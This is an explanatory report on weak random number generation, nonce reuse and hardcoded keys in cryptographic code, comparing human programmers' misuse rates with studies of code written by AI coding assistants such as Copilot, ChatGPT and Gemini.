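# Weak randomness and key handling in cryptographic code written by AI coding assistants

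## What secure random values, nonces and keys require

Cryptographic software encrypts data, signs messages, protects passwords and issues the tokens that keep users logged in. Nearly all of it uses a small set of public algorithms that have withstood years of analysis, so its security usually depends on the values those algorithms are given, namely keys and the random numbers from which programs make keys. Weak randomness and poor key handling are flaws in those values. A program may draw a key from a predictable source, encrypt two messages with a number meant for one, or store a password in its source code, and the encryption algorithm will still run as designed. Programmers have made these mistakes for decades, and coding assistants, language models that write or complete code on request, now make them too, having learned from public code that contains them.

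### Predictable and unpredictable generators

A random number generator computes a long stream of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The arithmetic adds no randomness, so the same seed always gives the same stream. General-purpose generators are designed for simulations and games, where speed and an even spread of values matter and nobody is trying to guess the next number. An observer can work out their internal state from their output. Python's `random` module, for example, uses the Mersenne Twister algorithm, and anyone who has collected 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can calculate all the later ones.

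A cryptographically secure pseudorandom number generator (CSPRNG) also computes its output from a seed, but it is designed so that an attacker cannot feasibly predict the next bit noticeably better than by chance, however much output they have collected. Operating systems run a CSPRNG and seed it from physical sources such as the timing of hardware events, so a programmer only has to use the right call to get its output.

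| Language | General-purpose generator (wrong for secrets) | CSPRNG (right for secrets) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `random.randint()`, `random.choice()` | `secrets.token_bytes()`, `secrets.choice()` |
| Java | `java.util.Random`, `Math.random()` | `java.security.SecureRandom` |
| JavaScript | `Math.random()` | `crypto.getRandomValues()` in browsers, `crypto.randomBytes()` in Node.js |

Calls to secure and insecure random number generators are easy to confuse. In Java, `SecureRandom` is a subclass of `Random`, so code that passes either one to a method expecting a `Random` compiles and runs.

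### Seeds and entropy

Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a value is. A value chosen uniformly at random from 2^k possibilities has k bits, so a 256-bit key from a properly seeded CSPRNG has 256. When some values are more likely than others, the usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log2(p), which averages over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each. This average can be high even when one value is easy to guess. If a program outputs one fixed key half the time and a uniformly random 128-bit key the other half, its Shannon entropy is about 65 bits, yet an attacker who tries the fixed key first succeeds half the time. Min-entropy, −log2(p_max), depends only on the probability of the most likely value, and is 1 bit in this example. It is the safer measure for keys and passwords because an attacker tries the most likely value first.

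No generator can output more entropy than its seed contains. If a program seeds a general-purpose generator with the clock time in whole seconds and then draws a 256-bit key, an attacker who knows the year in which it ran has 365 × 24 × 3,600 = 31,536,000 (about 2^25) seeds to try. Each seed leads to exactly one key, so there are about 2^25 possible keys rather than 2^256. At a million attempts a second, trying all of them takes about half a minute. Seeding with the time in milliseconds adds only about 10 bits.

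Libbitcoin Explorer, a cryptocurrency tool, failed in nearly this way. It created wallet secrets with the Mersenne Twister, which limited the entropy to 32 bits whatever length the user asked for, according to *CVE-2023-39910* (2023), an entry in OSV, an open database of software flaws. A CSPRNG also needs a good seed. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022), a study of cryptographic mistakes in Java projects, says that a secure random number in Java requires both the dedicated class and a seed that nobody can predict.

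### Nonces and what reuse costs

Authenticated encryption hides a message and detects tampering. Its two most common forms are AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305. Both take a secret key and a nonce, a number that the program must use only once with that key. The nonce can be sent unencrypted with the encrypted message.

The reason for the rule lies in how these schemes encrypt. From the key and the nonce they compute a string of pseudorandom bits, the keystream S, and combine it with the message P by exclusive or (XOR), a bit-by-bit operation that undoes itself when repeated. The encrypted message is C = P ⊕ S. If a program encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, the keystream is the same both times, and

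C1 ⊕ C2 = (P1 ⊕ S) ⊕ (P2 ⊕ S) = P1 ⊕ P2.

If two messages are encrypted with the same keystream, anyone who intercepts both can XOR the encrypted messages to cancel the keystream and get the XOR of the two originals. Someone who knows or correctly guesses part of one message can then read the part at the same position in the other.

Nonce reuse in GCM also lets an attacker recover the authentication key and forge messages (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026, *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*). GCM attaches a tag to each message so that the recipient can detect changes. It computes the tag by evaluating a polynomial built from the encrypted message at a secret point, then adding a mask. The secret point is the authentication key and depends only on the encryption key, while the mask depends on both the encryption key and the nonce. Two tags made with the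 same key and nonce share a mask, so subtracting one from the other removes it and leaves an equation with the secret point as its only unknown. ChaCha20-Poly1305 derives a new authentication key for each nonce, so reusing a nonce allows forgeries only under that nonce.

Elsayed and colleagues also write that a secure program needs a fresh, unpredictable nonce for each encryption. This is stricter than GCM requires, since a predictable counter is safe as long as no value repeats under the same key. Values can repeat when a program restarts its counter from zero or when two servers share a key but keep separate counts, and random nonces are a popular way to avoid this.

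Random nonces can repeat by chance. Among n nonces there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N when N values are possible, so the chance of at least one collision is roughly n²/(2N), as long as the result is small. GCM's standard nonce has 96 bits, so after 2^32 messages the estimate is 2^64 / 2^97 = 2^-33, about one in 8.6 billion. NIST, the US standards agency, limits a key to 2^32 messages when nonces are random.

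All of this assumes that nonces are drawn uniformly from 2^96 values. If a program reseeds its generator from the clock before each message, and the only possible seeds are the 2^25 in the attacker's one-year window, the estimated chance of a repeated nonce reaches one half after fewer than 6,000 messages. Unciphered's *Randstorm*, a history of weak browser randomness, describes a similar problem with web identifiers. A developer built 22-character identifiers with `Math.random()` and expected one collision in 6 billion requests, but there was an even chance of a collision after only 30,000. By the same formula, the generator was producing only about 2^30 different identifiers.

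### Initialization vectors, salts and stored keys

An initialization vector (IV) is the starting value of an encryption mode. In GCM, the IV is the nonce and can be a counter. Cipher block chaining (CBC), an older mode that is still common, requires an unpredictable IV. CBC combines the IV with the first block of the message before encrypting that block, so if the IV is constant, messages with the same opening still share an opening once encrypted. An IV that changes predictably, such as a counter, is also unsafe in CBC, because an attacker who can get the program to encrypt chosen text can use the prediction to check guesses about earlier messages.

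Passwords need different treatment because people choose them badly. A key derivation function turns a secret into a key, and when the secret is a password, the function is deliberately slow. PBKDF2, a widely used one, repeats an inner computation as many times as the programmer specifies. With 10,000 repetitions, each guess requires 10,000 times as much computation from an attacker, which is like adding about 13 bits to the password. Wickert and colleagues treat fewer than 10,000 repetitions as a low-severity misuse.

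The function also takes a salt, a random value that need not be secret and that makes equal passwords give different keys. Without a salt, an attacker can test each guess against all the stolen records at once, or use a table prepared in advance. *CrySL* (Krüger, Späth and colleagues, 2017) describes a Java library class for password-based keys that accepts a password with no salt, and the default implementation does not create one.

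Even a securely generated key should not be stored in source code. A hardcoded secret, meaning a key or password written into the code or a configuration file, is exposed to everyone who receives the program or has access to its repository. Deleting it later leaves a copy in the version history. Krüger and colleagues cite research by Rasthofer and others on smartphone apps that rely on cloud services, virtually all of which contained hardcoded keys that anyone could extract by decompiling the app. Programs usually avoid this by fetching the key when they run, from the operating system's key store, a secrets manager or dedicated hardware.

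Studies of these flaws mostly sort them by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of kinds of software flaw. Six of its entries recur in work on coding assistants:

| Number | Name in the list | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-321 | Use of Hard-coded Cryptographic Key | An encryption key typed into the source |
| CWE-329 | Generation of Predictable IV with CBC Mode | The same sixteen zero bytes for each message |
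| CWE-330 | Use of Insufficiently Random Values | Any guessable value where security needs an unguessable one |
| CWE-335 | Incorrect Usage of Seeds in Pseudo-Random Number Generator | Seeding from the clock |
| CWE-338 | Use of Cryptographically Weak Pseudo-Random Number Generator | A login token from `Math.random()` |
| CWE-798 | Use of Hard-coded Credentials | A database password in the source |

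CWE-335 and CWE-338 are special cases of CWE-330, and CWE-321 is a special case of CWE-798, so different studies can list the same line of code under different numbers. Researchers also apply entries more broadly than they are defined. Elsayed and colleagues classify reused GCM nonces under CWE-329, although its official name specifies CBC and a separate entry, CWE-323, covers nonce reuse.

### Why ordinary tests pass

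The natural way to test encryption code is to encrypt a message, decrypt it and compare the result with the original. A program with a hardcoded key passes this test, and so does one that always uses the same nonce, because decryption needs only the key and nonce that encryption used. A program that uses an obsolete cipher also runs to completion. Krüger and colleagues distinguish functional correctness, which lets a program run and finish successfully, from the security guarantees it provides, and note that developers often achieve only functional correctness.

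Compilers offer little more help. The compiler for Rust, a language known for strict checking, verifies the length of a key or nonce before the program runs, but Elsayed and colleagues point out that it cannot detect whether two calls share a nonce. Testing habits can even encourage predictable values, since programmers often fix the seed so that tests give the same result each time.

Statistical tests cannot show that random numbers are unpredictable. They count how often each bit or pattern appears, which can expose a crude generator. But suppose a program encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES, a standard cipher, under a key made entirely of zeros. The result should pass any practical statistical test, because good ciphers produce output that looks random, yet anyone who knows the method can reproduce every bit. Entropy is a property of the process that generated the numbers,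 so testing the numbers alone cannot establish it.

People reviewing the output also struggle to spot a weak generator unless it repeats itself often, according to the security firm Zellic. Even frequent repeats may go unnoticed if nobody is checking for them. A flaw in the Debian version of Linux, made public in 2008, went undetected for nearly two years. It left SSH keys (used to log in to servers) with only 15 bits of entropy, or 32,768 possible keys, so any collection of about 220 keys of the same type probably contained a duplicate.

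Makers of specialised security hardware have missed such flaws for longer. Coldcard is a hardware wallet, a device that stores the keys to a user's Bitcoin. According to ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an integration error in March 2021 made its firmware generate wallet seeds with a deterministic software generator instead of the chip's hardware one. The error had existed for more than five years when attackers moved about $70.2 million in Bitcoin from 1,196 addresses within 41 minutes in July 2026. Galaxy Research linked the theft to the error by analysing the pattern of transfers, which is circumstantial evidence.

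### How often human programmers make these mistakes

A flaw rate for coding assistants means little without a comparable rate for people. Researchers have measured human code mainly through static analysis, in which a program checks code without running it. They look for misuse, which means calling a sound cryptographic library in a way that loses the protection it offers. Misuse causes far more vulnerabilities than broken libraries do. Krüger and colleagues report that Lazar and others examined 269 published cryptographic vulnerabilities and found that developers' misuse of a library caused 223 of them.

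The best-known figure comes from Egele and others, who in 2013 checked 11,748 Android apps that call cryptographic functions and found that 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of six basic rules. Krüger and colleagues applied a much larger set of rules to 10,001 Google Play apps, all updated in 2017. Of these, 4,071 used Java's standard cryptographic library, and 96% of those misused it at least once. The version published in 2018, *CrySL* (Krüger, Späth and colleagues), gives the rate as 95%.

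Those headline numbers mostly reflect the use of hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file or message, rather than problems with keys and randomness. Hash functions accounted for about 82% of the violations in the largest category of the 2017 analysis, and a manual check found that most of these came from the outdated functions MD5 and SHA-1. Excluding hash functions, 1,119 apps, or 27%, still broke a rule in that category.

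Java projects outside Android do somewhat better. *The Impact of Developer Experience in Using Java Cryptography* (Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and colleagues, 2019) ran the same analyser, CogniCrypt, on 2,324 open-source projects and found at least one misuse in 1,682 of them (72%). Of 9,160 individual uses, 5,897 (64%) were insecure. More experienced developers did no better by any measure of experience tested, such as the number of projects or the number of cryptographic functions used.

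Programmers who called `SecureRandom` almost always called it correctly. The classes that wrap a key or hold an initialization vector were among the worst, with at most 6.58% of uses correct. The `SecureRandom` result covers only people who had already picked the secure generator, since `java.util.Random` is not part of the cryptographic library. The 6.58% figure also needs care, because the analyser reports a misuse whenever it cannot prove that a value came from a safe source. Krüger and colleagues explain that one initialization vector of unproven origin can lead to a warning about a key and then another about the cipher that uses it. The number of warnings therefore overstates the number of separate mistakes.

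Some warnings are also harmless. Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020), in *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild*, found misuse in 85% of the uses they analysed. They inspected half the results by hand, discussed them with the projects' maintainers, and concluded that not every misuse has severe consequences. Wickert and colleagues studied 936 Java projects, most of them run by professional developers, and found misuse in 185 (88%) of the 210 that used cryptography. In a random sample of 157 warnings, a quarter of those about the standard hash class concerned code with no security purpose, such as computing a fingerprint of a file. But under their threat model, about 43% of all the misuses were highly severe, a class that includes hardcoded keys.

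Human programmers often get cryptography wrong, but the share of projects with a serious and exploitable flaw is lower than 88% or 95%, and none of these studies establishes how much lower. The percentages also can't be compared directly with those for coding assistants. Most research on assistants reports a vulnerability rate, the share of generated programs in which a checker detects at least one flaw, and the programs are usually short and written for a single task. The average project in the 2019 study contained 3.9 uses of cryptography, so it had several chances to fail. The 64% rate per use is probably the fairer comparison, although it is also inflated.

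### The CryptoJS weakness

A case from August 2026 involves a long-lived flaw of this kind in CryptoJS, a free library of cryptographic functions for JavaScript. Some cryptocurrency wallets used the library's random-byte function to create recovery phrases, the lists of words from which a wallet derives all its private keys. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-71851*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the function used a homemade variant of a general-purpose generator and seeded it from `Math.random()`. A request for 128 bits of randomness produced only about 2^39 possible results, few enough to try one by one on ordinary hardware. A request for 256 bits produced about 2^47, which added only about 8 bits of protection.

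No coding assistant was involved. The weak generator dates from June 2014, and according to the advisory on Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-71851* page, the developers added it in response to a complaint that the library's random bytes were "not random enough". Versions 3.2.0 and 3.2.1 replaced it with a secure source, but version 3.3.0 restored the weak generator because the developers considered the replacement a breaking change for existing users. Version 4.0.0 brought a lasting fix in February 2020, but wallets that had used the old function kept their old phrases.

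The security company Coinspect uncovered the consequences while investigating a series of thefts it named Ill Bloom. When The Hacker News (2026) covered the investigation in July, Coinspect had identified five vulnerable wallet programs but was withholding their names. The names and the full losses appeared in August. *От 2^128 до жалких 2^39* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Coinspect's findings, lists 2,114 compromised phrases and at least $5.69 million stolen in two waves, one on May 27 and the other from May 30 to July 13. The advisory gives a lower bound of about $5 million for the same waves.

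Two points in the advisory apply well beyond this library. First, a program that includes an old version of CryptoJS is vulnerable only if it used that function to generate a secret, so a dependency scan cannot tell a vulnerable program from a safe one. Second, passing the weak output through a hash or a key derivation function does not restore the missing entropy. Standard wallets already apply 2,048 rounds of PBKDF2, which multiplies the work per guess by 2^11 but leaves the number of guesses at 2^39.

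A software update also does not repair a secret that already exists. A phrase from the weak generator is just as guessable after its owner updates the wallet or types the phrase into a new hardware device. The owner has to generate a new phrase and move the money.

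## How often assistants choose a predictable random source

Four main studies have counted weak random sources in code from coding assistants, with results ranging from zero to 18%. These figures aren't directly comparable because one is a share of all the flaws found, another is a share of conversations, and some of the counts include random numbers that have no security purpose. The code came from models that date from 2024 or earlier and have since been replaced by much stronger ones. The counts therefore describe only past assistants, but weak random sources are still difficult to count.

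### Copilot code on GitHub

The highest figure comes from *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (Fu, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers searched GitHub for projects and files whose authors credited an AI tool, using phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot", and discarded solutions to programming exercises. This left 733 Python and JavaScript files, mostly from 2022 and 2023, of which 672 were attributed to Copilot, an assistant that completes code in the editor. They ran two static analysers on each file, CodeQL and either Bandit (for Python) or ESLint (for JavaScript). Two of the researchers then checked the warnings by hand.

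One study found 628 weaknesses in 200 of the files it examined. The most common was CWE-330, the use of insufficiently random values, with 114 cases (18.15%).

The 18% is a share of the flaws found, not of the files. The 114 cases were in at most 114 files, or 15.6% of the sample, and the real share of files is probably well below that, because the flagged files contained about three weaknesses each. The 18% also depends on how common the other flaws are. If Copilot had made half as many mistakes of every other kind, the same 114 cases would have made up 31% of the total.

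CWE-330 was the most common weakness in Python but was not among the top five in JavaScript, where the fifth had at most 11 cases, so at least 103 of the 114 CWE-330 cases must be in Python files. JavaScript programs need random numbers too, so differences between the scanning tools probably explain much of the gap. Bandit warns about almost any call to Python's `random` module. The ESLint security plugin has no rule against `Math.random()`, and CodeQL reports that function only when its output reaches something that looks sensitive, such as a variable named `password`.

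Fu and colleagues also observed that game code is prone to CWE-330, and suggested that complex logic and player input might be the cause. A simpler explanation is that games roll dice, shuffle cards and place enemies using random numbers that don't need to be secret. About 16% of the Python files were game code. The manual check was meant to remove false alarms, but it seems to have left in these harmless uses, since games would otherwise hardly stand out for this weakness.

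### The same line in two programs

Whether a general-purpose generator is a flaw depends on what the program does with the number. Take this line of Python:

`code = random.randint(100000, 999999)`

In a dungeon game, `code` might select the map for the next level. A player who predicts it gains little, and the developer may want to fix the seed so that players can replay a favourite map. In a web shop, the same line might create the six-digit code that the site emails to a customer who has forgotten a password. An attacker who has seen enough of the generator's output can predict later codes and use them to get into customers' accounts.

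The web shop should use `secrets.randbelow(900000) + 100000`, which draws unpredictably from the same 900,000 values. The shop also needs to limit wrong guesses, because 900,000 possibilities is less than 20 bits. The same change would make the game worse, because the `secrets` module can't be seeded and the maps would no longer be replayable.

Bandit gives the same warning for both programs because it matches the call to `random.randint`. The code that shows what the number is for is the code that sends the email, perhaps in a different file. A short snippet may not show its purpose at all. A function that returns eight random letters could be used to name a temporary file or to identify a logged-in user, and a programmer who wrote it for the first purpose may later reuse it for the second.

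Models often use a predictable random source where it does no harm. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), a study of how well language models draw random samples, had Gemini models write and run Python code for ordinary sampling tasks. The code always included a call to `random.randint()`. Bandit would flag all of this code, although the tasks involved no secret.

An assistant should arguably use the secure generator whenever the purpose is unclear. The call is slower, and the programmer can't repeat a run by fixing the seed, but these drawbacks are usually small. Even so, using a predictable generator for a dice roll is not always a vulnerability, so a study that counts dice rolls will overstate the danger.

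### Real conversations with ChatGPT

In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) extracted 82,843 conversations in which versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written code from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. Of the extracted conversations, 3,032 contained code that generates random numbers. The researchers ran OpenGrep, a static analyser that matches patterns in source code, and reviewed the detected samples by hand in context. They counted a weakness only if the random number had a security use, such as a password or a nonce.

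The paper reports 17 cases, 15 in Java and 2 in Python. It gives the rate as 0.47%, but 17 out of 3,032 is 0.56%.

OpenGrep's random-number rules matched 2,810 of the Python snippets in the collection, or about one in 22, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues kept only two cases after review.

The rules matched 150 Java snippets, of which 15 (10%) were confirmed cases, compared with 0.07% in Python. The difference may reflect how people use the two languages, since Python scripts often draw random numbers for simulations and data analysis. With only 17 cases in total, the difference is weak evidence that the models wrote less secure Java.

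Even the reviewed figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT chose a weak source when the program needed a strong one, which would be the most useful rate to know. The 3,032 conversations include those in which any generator would have been good enough. The published result is consistent with a failure rate of 50% if only 34 of the conversations needed an unpredictable value, or 1% if 1,700 did.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between kinds of flaw. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the random-number result as significantly better than those for other vulnerabilities. Their rules for weak hash functions, for example, flagged 54 of the 264 conversations whose code used hashing. But programs that compute hashes probably have a security purpose more often than programs that draw random numbers, and the hash figure depends more on pattern matching.

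The researchers also gave 1,126 of the original prompts to five newer models from OpenAI, Cohere and Alibaba. They mainly measured the average severity of the flaws, using weights of 5, 3 and 1, and gave insecure random number generation the lowest weight. That weight is debatable, because the harm from a weak generator can range from trivial to ruinous depending on what it protects. In the CryptoJS case, a weak generator exposed the keys to people's money.

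### Programming tasks that invite security flaws

Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation*, gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 150 short descriptions of artificial tasks instead of real requests. They discarded incomplete or irrelevant programs and scanned the remaining Python code with Bandit. The tasks came from a collection that targets 18 kinds of weakness, but not CWE-330, so any weak random values appeared in code for tasks meant to test something else.

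When the prompt did not mention security, Bandit reported CWE-330 16 times in 131 programs from GPT-3, 17 times in 145 from GPT-3.5 and 13 times in 144 from GPT-4, typically for calls to `random.random` or `random.randint`. One program can cause several warnings, so at most 12%, 12% and 9% of the programs were affected. The warnings made up 21%, 20% and 12% of all the weaknesses Bandit found. These shares are close to the 18% from GitHub, which is unsurprising because most of the GitHub cases were in Python, where Bandit is the tool that flags such calls.

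Tony and colleagues then varied the prompt. The table gives the number of CWE-330 warnings for each version.

| What the prompt added | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| The word "secure" | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Measures against the weakness that the task targets | 11 | 19 | 6 |
| A request to prevent the top weaknesses in the CWE list | 30 | 7 | 0 |
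| The word "secure" and a request to think step by step | 17 | 13 | 3 |
| The word "secure", then a review and revision of the model's own code | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| The word "secure" and the role of a security expert | 15 | 10 | 11 |

The zeros for GPT-4 are more informative than the other numbers. Bandit reports too many weak generators but rarely misses a call to `random`, so a count of zero is good evidence that the programs did not use that module. With both prompts, the models switched to more secure sources such as `secrets`. The zeros don't show that the 13 original warnings were real flaws, because replacing a harmless call also removes a warning.

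The same request to prevent the top weaknesses raised the number of warnings for GPT-3 from 16 to 30. Listing specific measures had little effect on the count for GPT-3.5, perhaps because the measures addressed each task's target weakness, which was never weak randomness. All of these counts are small.

To check Bandit, Tony and colleagues inspected 315 programs by hand and found strong agreement with its results (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). The check covered all types of weakness together. It is weaker support for the random-number counts, because whether a predictable source is unsafe depends on what the number is used for.

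A repair experiment on the GitHub code is consistent with these results. Fu and colleagues gave the flawed files to Copilot Chat, a conversational tool based on GPT-4. Using its standard repair command, the tool removed 5 of 55 cases of CWE-330. It removed 13 when asked whether the code had a security weakness and, if so, to fix it. It removed 54 when the prompt included the analyser's warning.

The model could evidently write the secure call once someone pointed to the line. The low numbers are harder to interpret. If some of the 55 cases did not need secure randomness, such as dice rolls, leaving them alone was correct, but the experiment counted it as a failure. If most of them did need it, the older models often knew how to write the secure call but did not use it without a specific cue.

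### ChatGPT compared with Stack Overflow

These counts don't show whether a person would have done better. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, compared ChatGPT with Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They took security-related questions with Java answers from 2008 to 2017 and put the same questions to a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. They analysed the code with CodeQL, which needed code that compiles, so only 108 pairs of snippets remained.

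The human answers had 3 cases of CWE-330 (insufficiently random values), 3 of CWE-338 (a cryptographically weak generator) and 16 of CWE-335 (incorrect use of seeds), while ChatGPT's answers had none of these weaknesses. Only the difference in CWE-335 was statistically significant.

Asking both sources the same question strengthens the design, because the code should then have a similar purpose on both sides. Still, the human answers were better than the total of 22 cases implies. The counts for CWE-330 and CWE-338 are probably the same three cases, since CodeQL can report one finding under several entries. All 16 cases of CWE-335 came from a rule called "Random used only once", which looks for code that creates a new generator each time it needs a number. Doing this can make the numbers less evenly distributed, but fixing it doesn't make them unpredictable. A programmer who draws every login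 token from a single `java.util.Random` object satisfies the rule and still issues predictable tokens.

Finding no failures in a small sample also doesn't rule out a fair number in a larger one. When an event occurs in none of n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. For 108 snippets, that is 2.8%. If only 30 of the snippets needed a random value, the limit for those is about 10%.

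GPT-3.5 avoided a careless habit common in old Java answers, but this result does not show that its code was safer overall. CodeQL found at least one weakness in 87 of the 108 ChatGPT snippets and in 83 of the human ones, although the human snippets contained more weaknesses in total.

### Why the figures differ

The table sets out what each study measured.

| Study | Sample | Detector | Result for weak randomness |
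|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 733 files credited to AI tools on GitHub | CodeQL with Bandit or ESLint, then a manual check | 114 of 628 weaknesses (18.15%) |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 3,032 ChatGPT conversations with random-number code | OpenGrep, then a manual check of purpose | 17 cases (0.56%) |
| Tony and colleagues | 420 Python programs from prompts that did not mention security | Bandit | 46 warnings, in at most 11% of programs |
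| Hamer and colleagues | 108 ChatGPT answers to Java security questions | CodeQL | No cases, against 22 reports in human answers |

Different denominators explain part of the spread. The GitHub result falls from 18.15% of weaknesses to at most 15.6% of files, near the upper limit of 11% from the artificial tasks. The denominator alone can't explain the gap between these figures and 0.56%. Judging each snippet's purpose probably explains most of that gap, as the fall from 2,810 matched snippets to two cases in Python suggests.

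The rate also depends on the kind of request. People who use ChatGPT for everyday scripts often want random numbers for games or sample data, while questions about Java security are more likely to concern keys and passwords. The rate can therefore be low in everyday conversations and high in programs that handle secrets. None of the four studies measures the share of programs with a weak source among those that needed a strong one, which is the rate that would matter most to a developer.

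### Evidence on newer models

No 2026 study seems to have tested the choice of random source on its own in tasks that imply a need for security without stating it. This is a serious gap because such requests are common. Someone who wants a password-reset page may ask for one without mentioning unpredictable numbers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that users rarely ask about the security of the code they request.

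*CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark for cryptographic code, includes a label for weak randomness. The seven widely used models it tested had high vulnerability rates with neutral prompts, and explicit security guidance improved them only modestly. These overall rates combine weak randomness with other cryptographic mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate how often assistants choose a predictable random source.

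*Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) tests the choice between a cryptographic and a general-purpose random generator separately, as one of ten categories. The category has five prompts in each of four programming languages, and each model attempted every prompt 30 times, producing 600 programs per model. Across all ten categories, between 46% and 64% of programs used the secure option, depending on the model. The five models are small open ones from 2024, so the evidence is less current than its publication date suggests.

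*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of how the security of generated code has changed over time, reports weaknesses including forged log entries, unchecked signatures and memory errors, but no form of weak randomness. This is encouraging only if the tasks often called for secret values, because otherwise the flaw had little opportunity to appear.

Encryption tasks make the purpose of random values clear, because a program that encrypts data uses them mainly as keys and nonces. Elsayed and colleagues examined 240 Rust programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder wrote for AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305 encryption. But the prompts named the encryption algorithm, which made the need for security much clearer than a request for a password-reset page does.

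## Nonce and initialization vector reuse in generated code

A program that takes its nonce from a CSPRNG can still be insecure if it uses that nonce twice. Elsayed and colleagues looked for this mistake in their April 2026 study of Rust encryption code. The study covers 240 programs, ten for each combination of three models, two ciphers and four prompt styles. Only 56 compiled, and the researchers checked only those for security flaws. They report that 57% of these were vulnerable, but nearly all of those cases involve error handling. The critical flaws were one reused nonce and one hardcoded key, and no program used a weak generator.

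### One nonce, two encryption calls

Gemini wrote the program that reused a nonce. Shortened and without its error handling, the code is:

```rust
let nonce = ChaCha20Poly1305::generate_nonce(&mut OsRng);
let first = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, plaintext.as_ref());
// later in the program
let second = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, Payload { msg: plaintext, aad: associated_data });
```

`OsRng` is the operating system's secure generator, so the first line is correct. But both `encrypt` calls wrongly use the same nonce with the same key.

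Both calls also encrypt the same message, probably because the program was demonstrating two ways to call the library. The second call adds associated data, which the cipher protects against tampering but does not encrypt. Because the messages are identical, an eavesdropper learns only that they match. The authentication tags are a more serious problem because they cover different data, which lets an attacker forge messages under that nonce. If a developer copied the pattern and encrypted two different messages, the contents of those messages would be at risk too.

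The prompt for this program asked Gemini to name the most critical security requirement and explain how to generate nonces securely before writing any code.

Rust's compiler can prevent some kinds of reuse, because a caller normally cannot use a value again after a function takes ownership of it. But `encrypt` only borrows the nonce, as the `&` indicates, so the variable remains available, which is convenient because decryption needs the same nonce. The example in RustCrypto's *AES-GCM*, the documentation for the AES library named in the prompts, encrypts and then decrypts with one `nonce` variable. The compiler would also accept a second encryption with that variable, because it borrows the nonce in the same way as a legitimate decryption.

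### How the prompts compared

| Prompt style | What it added to the basic request | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 21 of 60 |
| Security-focused | Mistakes to avoid, with the correct call for each | 17 of 60 |
| Constraint-based | Secure code, error handling and a working program | 14 of 60 |
| Chain-of-thought | Brief answers to three questions about the cipher before the code | 4 of 60 |

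Each of the three models produced 18 to 20 programs that compiled, out of 80, but they succeeded on different ciphers. None of the ChaCha20-Poly1305 programs from GPT-4o or DeepSeek Coder compiled, while 15 of Gemini's 18 successes used that cipher.

Elsayed and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting harms cryptographic code, and they report a p-value of 0.002 for the effect of prompt style. Their test treats the 240 programs as independent, but they were not. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so the model chose the most likely continuation at each step and ten runs of one prompt gave similar programs. For DeepSeek Coder, all ten programs compiled in two combinations of prompt and cipher, and none did in the other six. All ten of GPT-4o's programs for AES with the security-focused prompt also compiled.

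Those three combinations produced 30 of the 56 programs that compiled. The study is therefore closer to 24 experiments than to 240, with only six for each prompt style. Chain-of-thought prompting may well have hurt these models, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The paper's sample sizes are also inconsistent. One table lists 60 programs for each pairing of model and cipher, but the design produces 40. The table is probably wrong, because the paper's overall AES success rate of 34.2% matches 41 of 120 programs, which is consistent with 40 per pairing. With 40 as the denominator, GPT-4o's success rate on AES rises from 30% to 45%.

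### The 57% figure

The researchers' own analyser flagged 32 of the 56 compiled programs (57.1%), all of them for calling `unwrap()` or `expect()` on a cryptographic operation. A Rust operation that can fail returns either a value or an error, and both calls extract the value or halt execution on an error. If a server calls `unwrap()` on the result of decryption, an attacker may be able to crash it by sending a corrupted message. But the call does not reveal keys or messages, and it is harmless in a short demonstration that decrypts its own output.

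Elsayed and colleagues rate the problem as medium severity and classify it as CWE-252 (Unchecked Return Value), which is an odd fit because `unwrap()` does check the result. Without these cases, the vulnerability rate falls to 2 in 56, or 3.6%.

The error-handling result shows that models other than DeepSeek Coder often ignored the security-focused prompt's explicit instruction not to use `unwrap()` on cryptographic operations. None of DeepSeek Coder's 20 compiled programs had the error-handling problem, so all 32 cases were among the other 36 programs. Of those 36, 17 came from the security-focused prompt. Only four of the 36 avoided the problem, so at least 13 of the 17 had it.

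One reused nonce in 56 programs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 9% for the rate of reuse, even if the programs are treated as independent. The result is also weak evidence about longer programs, because a program could satisfy the prompts by encrypting a single message, and such a program cannot reuse a nonce. A more useful rate would count only the programs that encrypted at least two messages under one key. If only five did, the rate of reuse among them was 20%.

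### Detecting reuse in source code

To find nonce reuse, the analyser searches for calls to `encrypt` and extracts the name of the nonce variable from each. If two calls use the same name, it searches the code between them for a source of fresh randomness, such as `OsRng` or `generate_nonce`, and reports reuse if it finds none. It also finds the end of each loop body by counting opening and closing braces, then flags any body that encrypts without drawing fresh randomness.

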